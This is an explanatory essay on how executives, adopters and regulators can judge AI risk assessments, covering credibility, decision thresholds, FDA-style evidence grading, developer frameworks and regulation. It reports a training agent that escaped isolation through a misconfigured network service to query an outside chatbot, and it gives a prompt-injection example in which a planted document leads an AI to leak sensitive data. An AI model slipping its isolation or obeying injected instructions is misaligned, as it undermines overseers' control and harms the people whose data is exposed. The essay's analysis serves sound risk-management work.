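# When to rely on an AI risk assessment: credibility, reproducibility and decisions with imprecise estimates

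## AI risk assessments and the people who rely on them

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harms an AI system could cause, how severe they would be and how likely they are. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have begun to publish assessments of their own models, and a few outside organisations publish others. Executives, customers, insurers and regulators act on these assessments, often without having helped produce them.

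A firm that sells laboratory software to universities might want to build its next product on Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic. Its head of risk could consult Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, points out that the report rates every category of harm "low" or below, including help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. The head of risk would have to decide whether "low" is good enough for the firm to sign a contract.

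For eleven months Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the weapons category in February, and in August it revised that rating for the worse. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic gave the February rating in good faith, but anyone who relied on it was also relying on a safeguard that was partly missing.

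### What goes into an assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show the hazard, pathway and harm in a risk. An AI system answers questions using a company's store of documents, and it can add outside documents to the store. An attacker gets a document with hidden instructions into the store. Later, the system retrieves the document to answer an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to an outsider. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is that an attacker can plant a document in the store. The pathway is the chain of steps from that weakness to the leak, and the harm is the breach of confidentiality.

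Severity is the size of the harm, and likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period. Wisakanto and colleagues grade severity in six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood in nine, from odds of 1:10 or shorter to odds longer than one to a trillion. Each level is a band, meaning a fixed range on a scale. An imprecise estimate is one given as a range or band, which assessors use when the evidence does not support a single number. One pathway can have several pairs of severity and likelihood grades. For example, a leak of one file might be fairly likely, and a leak of the whole customer database much less likely.

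Assessors estimate likelihoods from tests and records of past incidents. Where these are insufficient, they use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability judgements from specialists. Some assessors use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering in which they split an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates.

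A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so it covers only the start of a pathway to harm. If a model answers hard virology questions well, someone estimating the harm still has to judge who would try to misuse the model, whether the safeguards would stop them, and whether they could complete the steps it can't help with.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating the analysis of a risk from the decision to accept it, which requires criteria set in advance. One such criterion is a risk threshold, a level above which the developer must change, restrict or withhold the system. A cautious developer also keeps a safety margin between the estimated risk and the threshold, in case the estimate is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety,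 found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Without a numerical threshold, a risk described as "low", meaning that the harm will probably not happen, can come to be treated as tolerable without anyone having argued that it is.

The rating also leaves out how sure the assessors are. In August Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of "Model 2", an unreleased internal model, than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A "low" rating deserves different weight depending on whether the test behind it still distinguishes between models or every new model passes it.

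Even "risk" has two standard meanings. Ziosi and colleagues contrast a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, with the general management standard ISO 31000, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The head of risk at the software firm probably uses the second meaning. Anthropic's reports concentrate on a small number of catastrophic risks in the first sense, so a "low" rating in them doesn't help in judging whether the new product will leak students' records.

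### The documents a reader meets

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its intended uses, limits and test results. Ziosi and colleagues call the adoption of such documents uneven and observe that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Because a system card relies heavily on capability evaluations, the reader often has to work out how those capabilities could lead to harm.

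Risk reports are more recent. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, wrote a pilot in October 2025 as practice for later obligations under the company's own safety policy. They concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the first full report, which followed in February 2026, Anthropic set out to judge catastrophic risk by considering both what its systems can do and the measures that contain them, so a risk report covers more than test results. In the August edition, Anthropic argues its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) through eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The seventh is that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. A sceptical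 reader might well check the seventh claim first, since a pathway nobody thought of gets no rating.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases. The writers may define the stated use too narrowly to cover how people will actually use the system, and one failed claim can invalidate the whole argument. The first weakness matters to anyone buying a model, because the buyer's use may fall outside the one the safety case covers.

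Third-party reports, which come from outside the developer, differ a great deal in depth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has produced several kinds. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like that of employees. A risk assessment could be called "independently reviewed" whether the reviewers had that kind of access or only read an internal report.

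### Three kinds of user

A downstream user is anyone who acts on an assessment. The developer's decision-makers are the closest to the evidence. They decide whether to go on training a model, what safeguards to add, whether to release it, and whether their own staff may use it in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff already use the model heavily for coding and generating data, so Anthropic needed to judge its risk well before any question of a launch arose.

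An adopter is an organisation that buys, integrates, deploys or insures an AI system it did not build. Wisakanto and colleagues expect adopters to compare an assessment with their own tolerance for risk before they invest, and insurers to use it to estimate liabilities and set premiums. An adopter usually cannot change the model, but it can restrict what the model may do, add its own checks, negotiate the contract or decide not to proceed.

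Regulators decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to demand changes. At present they often rely on proxies such as the amount of training data, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standardised assessments would let them compare the safety of different systems directly. Regulators therefore need "low" from one developer to mean the same as "low" from another, which the other two can partly do without.

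Wisakanto and colleagues write that all three must perceive an assessment as sufficiently credible and trustworthy before they rely on it for critical decisions. They present this as a condition for their method to be useful, and they did not test it on actual users. As a description of behaviour it is probably too generous, since people under deadline rely on documents they half believe. It is more convincing as a standard for what users ought to require, but then the word "perceive" is a problem, because users can perceive an assessment as credible when it is not.

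### Trust, trustworthiness and influence

Trustworthiness is how much trust an assessment deserves, given the evidence and process behind it, regardless of how much trust users feel. Credibility is a form of trustworthiness. It is the degree to which that evidence and process justify relying on the assessment for a stated decision.

People can trust a risk assessment more or less than it deserves. A reader who had full confidence in Anthropic's February weapons rating trusted it too much, because the filters had a gap. The same report argued that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low, and METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material. An executive who accepted Anthropic's conclusion without looking at the argument or the review might have been right about the models but would still have had poor grounds for acting.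 A regulator who distrusts every developer's report can make the opposite mistake and hold up a system that a sound assessment had cleared.

An assessment's credibility also depends on the decision it is used for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore agree for the purpose of deciding whether to stop using the models, but may disagree about whether it is time for the precautions that come with the threshold.

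An outside reader has trouble settling such a difference. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic's concern that the details could speed up other developers is a serious one, but the redactions mean the reader has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the difficulty is more fundamental than redaction. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify.

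Research on older kinds of scientific advice helps to explain why some assessments change decisions and others go unused. David Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they increase credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Credibility, in their narrower sense, is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Salience is relevance to what the decision-maker needs to know. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was unbiased and treated people's differing values and interests fairly. A companion paper by Cash, Clark and Alcock draws on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. It also discusses trade-offs among the three attributes. For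 example, bringing more interested parties into an assessment can make it more legitimate but also make its science look negotiated.

None of those cases involved AI, but the attributes apply fairly easily to AI risk assessments. The August report could have impeccable evidence and still lack salience for the head of risk at the software firm, because it concerns catastrophes and her main worry is a data leak. A regulator might find it salient but doubt its legitimacy, because the developer graded its own models. However, Cash and colleagues studied the influence of assessments, and an influential assessment can be wrong.

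### Agreement and truth

Six terms describe how an estimate can be good or bad, and people use several of them interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose the true probability that a certain model will enable a serious attack in the next year is 1 in 100, although in practice nobody would know this. Team A estimates 1 in 1,100, then repeats the whole exercise a month later and gets 1 in 1,050. Team B, working separately, gets 1 in 900. Team C gives only a range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

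| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How narrow the stated estimate is | High for A and B; low for C, whose range spans a factor of 100 |
| Accuracy | How close the estimate is to the truth | A and B are too low by a factor of about ten; C's range contains the truth |
| Repeatability | The same team, using the same method on the same system, gets the same result again | Good: A's two figures differ by about 5% |
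| Reproducibility | A different team, assessing the same system, gets a result close enough for the purpose | Good for most purposes: A and B differ by about 20% |
| Validity | The degree to which a test or estimate captures the thing it is said to capture | Poor if A and B both relied on a written biology exam, which measures knowledge and misses practical help in a laboratory |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Unknown from one case |

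Judging whether a team's probabilities are well calibrated requires a record of many forecasts. If team A had given 2,000 events a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, about two should have happened. If twenty had happened, its probabilities would be far too low. A single year without an attack is almost no evidence either way, because even at the true figure of 1 in 100, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one.

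Whether two estimates are "close enough for the purpose" can depend on the scale used to compare them. The figures from A and B are nearly equal, but a scale of tenfold bands with a boundary at 1 in 1,000 separates them. On a coarser scale, they would count as identical.

If the risk threshold is 1 in 500, Teams A and B both report that the model passes by a wide margin. Their agreement is weak confirmation if both used the same exam, because the exam's blind spot biased both estimates in the same direction. The actual risk is five times the threshold. Only Team C's range includes it, but that range runs from well below the threshold to far above it, so the decision-maker still does not know whether to release the model.

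## Deciding how sound an assessment has to be

Since credibility depends on the decision, anyone relying on an assessment has to write the decision down first. The head of risk at the laboratory software firm would do better to ask "Shall we let the model read students' records in the version we ship in March, or ship without that feature?" than "Is Claude safe?", which is too vague to set a standard of evidence. The more specific question also includes the alternative. If the firm can ship a safer version at little cost, she doesn't need much evidence to choose it.

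Next she needs the cost of each possible error: relying on a reassuring assessment that is wrong, or turning down a feature that would have been fine. Suppose the feature would earn $200,000 a year and a leak of the records would cost $10 million. On expected cost alone, the feature is worth having while the yearly probability of a leak stays below 2%, because 2% of $10 million is $200,000. If an assessor puts the probability at 1 in 5,000, accepting the feature would still be right even if the true probability were fifty times higher. If the assessor puts it at 1 in 60, accepting the feature could be wrong if the estimate is too low by a little over 20%, and probably no team could estimate the probability that precisely.

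This sum covers only the firm's own losses. Students would bear part of the harm from a leak, and strangers nearly all of the harm from a catastrophe, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept weaker evidence than the people at risk would want.

She also has to ask how much the decision depends on this one assessment. If the firm runs its own security tests and can switch the feature off within an hour, a mistake in the developer's report does less damage than if the report were the only check. Wisakanto and colleagues intend their risk estimates for the first kind of situation, where decision-makers weigh them together with other evidence and with criteria for what is acceptable.

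### How drug regulation grades evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned these questions into a procedure for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a non-binding draft from January 2025. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility* (Vaibhavi M., 2026) still described it as a draft in September 2026.

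The procedure has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer, then defines the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role in answering it and what other evidence will count. It then grades the "model risk", plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. Model risk here is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

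The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant was observed in a clinic for 24 hours. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model's influence is high because nothing else would inform the decision, and the consequence of an error is high because a misclassified participant could have the reaction away from medical care. The model risk is therefore high. In the second example, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of Drug B. Consequence is again high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means. This lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

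The grade determines how much evidence the FDA wants. For some low-risk models, it may ask for minimal information. For high-risk models, it may want to know, among other things, where the training data came from, how the company kept the test data separate, and how uncertain the performance figures are. When a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA also urges companies to discuss the plan with it before carrying it out. Buyers of AI systems could also discuss assessment plans in advance, since someone who decides what counts as adequate only after reading a report will be tempted to accept it.

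If the evidence falls short, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the proposed use. Adopters of AI systems have most of these options too.

The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the grading of model risk from V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. Such simulations are easier to judge than systems that learn from data. According to *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Gamage and colleagues, 2025), the known laws behind a physical simulation should identify every input that matters, while a learned predictor may omit an important input because it hardly varied in the training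 data. The statement's procedure, which 35 specialists endorsed, starts by fixing the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful. The assessor then compares predictions with true values, measured with an error of at most a tenth of that limit.

These frameworks are all for judging computational models, so applying them to AI risk assessments is an analogy. The grading transfers fairly well, because influence and consequence matter for any piece of evidence. The testing mostly doesn't, because it requires comparing an estimate with a measured value, such as the amount of liquid in a vial. Nobody can measure the true yearly probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how far off an estimate of it is. A user who grades a decision as high-risk may therefore find that the evidence required for that grade doesn't exist. In that case, the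 sensible response is to change the decision so that it depends less on the assessment.

The table applies the two components to some decisions about AI systems. The grades are illustrative, and reasonable people could move several of them.

| Decision | Weight on the assessment | Consequence of an error | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank lets staff draft routine letters with a model and check them | Low | Low | The developer's public documents and a short trial |
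| A hospital lets doctors draft discharge summaries with a model | Medium, since tired doctors miss errors | High | A trial on the hospital's own cases that tests doctor and model together |
| A hospital lets a model alone decide which patients get a call back | High | High | Independent results from similar patients, then continuous monitoring |
| A developer releases its most capable model | High | Possibly catastrophic | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, outside review, a written argument for release |
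| A regulator asks a developer for more information | Low | Low | A plausible sign of a problem |
| A regulator orders a model off the market | High | High in both directions | Evidence that would survive a challenge in court |

### Releasing a model

The developer has more information about the model than anyone else. Its staff can test the model with the safeguards removed, read the training records and follow up alerts from internal use. They cannot know in advance what millions of outside users will do with the model, or which abilities their own testers failed to bring out. The company can require almost anything of itself, including more tests, a delay or an outside review, though each costs money and loses it time against its competitors.

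OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published an unusual amount about how it makes this decision. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the group works from. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold at which it poses serious risks, and a Safeguards Report assesses how well the protections work. Separate reports are useful because showing that a model is dangerous without safeguards requires different evidence from showing that the safeguards work, and either finding could be wrong.

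OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, gives more detail on the standard of evidence. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do or do by themselves. Testers first run large sets of automated evaluations as proxies for the dangerous capability. A low score can help rule out a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also uses attempts by human experts to break the model and more expensive tests by third parties. It treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompting could reveal more. As a simple safety margin, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

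Before release, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These conditions are probably the most useful part for anyone downstream, who could check them against events to know when to stop relying on the assessment.

The weak point in OpenAI's framework is the step from capability tiers to risk. OpenAI states that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but the public framework contains none of these probabilities. Its tiers describe capabilities in words, and OpenAI makes the final determination by a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The tiers for manipulation and most of those for loss of control are still exploratory. Outsiders can therefore see which questions OpenAI considers but not how close its decision was.

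OpenAI followed this procedure with Astra, a model it rated in the summer of 2026. It first warned that Astra might reach its highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI held back one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

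In November 2026 OpenAI described the path from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to release to outsiders, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail what the company tests at each stage in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

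During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. It needs evidence that the isolation works, so it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees then use the model on real work, where it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation at this stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour, partly by replaying records from its coding assistant. Before public release, it adds automated attacks, outside testing for the most capable models, and a review of the alerts from the employee stage. In the FDA's terms, one model passes through three contexts of use, and evidence that is sufficient for one may be nearly irrelevant to the next.

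On September 20 the research stage failed when an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company had overestimated how well it had isolated the agent, and monitoring limited the damage from that mistake, much as the batch measurements would limit the damage from a faulty vial camera. Still, two and a half hours is a long time for a backup safeguard. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

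OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. So for now, a regulator or customer who learns that a model "passed its safety review" should not assume that the argument behind it is like the one an airliner's certification requires. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has begun a pilot in which assessors from four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company.

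By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. What the frameworks commit companies to had practical importance because legislators were starting to base reporting duties on them.

### Deciding whether to intervene

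A regulator that acts on a false alarm keeps a useful product from the public and weakens its own standing for the next case, but people may be hurt if it waits because of a false reassurance. The regulator's one advantage over the developer is that it can take small steps. A request for information takes little effort and needs little justification, and the answer can supply the evidence for stronger action.

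In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The chapter's chairs drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

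A developer that signs the Code must make a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, determines whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds protections and repeats the process. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when access is widened. At least once a year, it checks whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues also state that the scrutiny and the detail of the documents should be proportionate to the risk. A separate recital applies the precautionary principle to risks for which the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

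Under the Code, a developer must estimate both the probability and the severity of a risk, but may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The requirements for model evaluations are stricter. Evaluations must have internal validity, so that the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test; external validity, so that the score holds outside the test; and reproducibility. METR (2025) included all three, along with safety margins, in a template that developers can adapt.

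The Code's reproducibility requirement covers the evaluations but not the risk estimate. Two teams could get the same score on a virology test and both comply with the rule, even if one rated the risk "moderate" and the other "critical". This is a serious gap for a regulator comparing developers, because the rating determines whether anyone acts. In the Code's defence, nobody yet has a method that would make the ratings agree, and requiring one might produce false precision.

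The Code also requires a safety margin when developers compare a risk with their criteria for accepting it. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched and found nobody qualified. In its public framework, which also serves as a summary of its compliance document under the Code, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside input.

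The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets access to the developer's unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption and receives a report on each model. But the Office depends on the developer for most of what it knows, and signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether the Commission can use these powers well depends on its staff. In their July 2025 statement, the Code's chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

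California relies more on public disclosure. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send that office summaries of how it assessed risks from internal use. The Act sets no minimum standard of rigour for the assessments, and the developer doesn't need permission to release a model.

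*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, and that SB 53 eases this problem by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The report also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and check assessments, has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and has no answer yet to AI that fully automates AI research. The need for more evaluation capacity bears most directly on whether anyone should rely on a published assessment, because until enough people can check assessments, readers have to take them mostly on trust.

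Three bills pending in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### Adopting a model

A hospital or bank sees less than the developer or the regulator. It can read the system card, any public risk report and the summaries that SB 53 requires. It can also run its own trials, which neither of the others can do for it. It usually can't see the unredacted reports or the alerts from internal use, or check whether the safeguards are running as described. Even Anthropic missed the gap in its bioweapon filters, so a customer could not have found it in the documents.

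The published assessments also cover models, whereas a hospital buys a system in which a model reads patient records through other software and overworked doctors act on what it writes. The EU Code's safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, although developers should consider how others are likely to build on the model. Unless a supplier has assessed that combination of model, software and users, the hospital has to assess it itself.

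Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft discharge summaries. It runs a trial in which doctors check 300 drafts closely and find no dangerous errors. By a standard statistical rule, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of drafts with dangerous errors is below 3 in 300, or 1%, if the trial cases resemble later ones. A hospital that writes 50,000 summaries a year could still face up to 500 dangerous drafts annually. The trial may be good enough if doctors reliably catch such errors in ordinary work, but it is far too small if the hospital plans to send the drafts out unread.

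Certificates can fill some of the gap. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which cover information security. They are relevant to a bank worried about its customers' data, but they do not show whether the model gives dangerous advice. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but Ziosi and colleagues class it among the standards that mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate general-purpose models. Even with a standard written for frontier AI, the hospital's own set-up would still need to be assessed.

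Adopters with more bargaining power can demand more from a developer. A large bank may be able to negotiate notice before the developer changes the model, prompt reports of incidents, access for testers and a right to leave the contract. A small clinic will probably have to accept standard terms or go elsewhere. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive in May 2026 that large enterprises already favour vendors that can demonstrate disciplined testing. This is one analyst's impression, and it leaves open whether buyers read the assessments or are just reassured that they exist.

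Adopters may have less insurance cover for AI mistakes than they expect. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data firm Verisk to exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. A hospital that counts on its insurer to cover a mistake would need to check its policy for this exclusion before estimating what a mistake would cost.

An adopter that can't get the evidence it needs can use the model in a way that requires less evidence. For example, a bank might want a model to freeze accounts it suspects of fraud, but have only the developer's tests on other banks' data as evidence. A wrongly frozen account can leave a family unable to pay the rent. The bank could instead have the model flag accounts for an employee to decide on, or allow it only to delay large transfers for an hour. Weaker evidence would be enough for either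 use, because the bank would rely less on the model if an employee made the decision, and a wrongly delayed transfer does less harm than a wrongly frozen account.

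## Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Someone who has settled how much evidence a decision needs can check an assessment in four steps. The first is to find the top-level claim, which the rest of the assessment is meant to support. The second is to list the evidence that the assessors offer for it, and the third is to state the assumption that connects that evidence to the claim. The last is to ask what observation would overturn the claim and whether anyone has looked for it.

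Naming the assumption is usually the hardest step, because assessors often leave it unstated. Suppose a supplier claims that its customer-service chatbot doesn't reveal personal data, and its evidence is 5,000 test conversations without a leak. The assumption is that the testers tried about as hard to extract the data as a thief would. If they asked only the questions ordinary customers ask, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the chatbot rarely leaks data by accident.

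Asking what would overturn a claim helps to expose claims that are too vague to test. A developer who says a model is "safe when used responsibly" can blame any harm on irresponsible use. Since no observation could count against this claim, test results cannot support it.

### Working through a system card

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A "CB-1" model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic's main conclusion, held "with some uncertainty", is that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.1, which has biological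 safeguards.

Most of the evidence came from experts and non-experts who tried to get the model's help with weapons. The model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. The panels were small, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including one on designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for that task. The model had a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models), up to two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

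The evidence supports the claim only if a well-funded team working for months could not get much more out of the model than a few experts did in limited sessions. For chemical weapons, results from three people are weak support for that assumption. The RNA test also assumes that a million tokens was enough to measure what the model can do.

The claim would be in serious doubt if a second panel, given more time, found that the model gave them help they would otherwise have needed from a scarce specialist. It would also be in serious doubt if the model's RNA score rose to the level of the best specialists when Anthropic raised the token budget. The token budget test would be fairly cheap to run, so a reader can reasonably ask for the result.

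A model below CB-2 can still make capable groups more dangerous. In the card for the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic did not conclude that only amateurs would benefit from a model below CB-2.

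The evidence for Mythos 5.1 supports the modest claim that the model probably can't replace a rare specialist, and Anthropic claims little more than that. The evidence is too thin to justify much confidence, so the decision to release the model publicly depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

### From a test score to a risk

A common mistake is to treat a capability score as a level of risk. Someone who treats a written biology benchmark this way assumes that a model that can answer the questions can also help a beginner do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in a laboratory.

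Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

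The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result supports only a tentative conclusion. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval ranges from the AI group succeeding about a quarter as often as the other group to 2.6 times as often.

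The other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

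The models helped with step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to notice these errors, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions would. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

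The trial is good evidence that strong benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not translate into a large practical gain for beginners. An assessor who infers a risk level directly from a score is therefore assuming a practical gain that may not exist. But the trial does not show that AI poses no biological risk. It covered beginners, not trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects.

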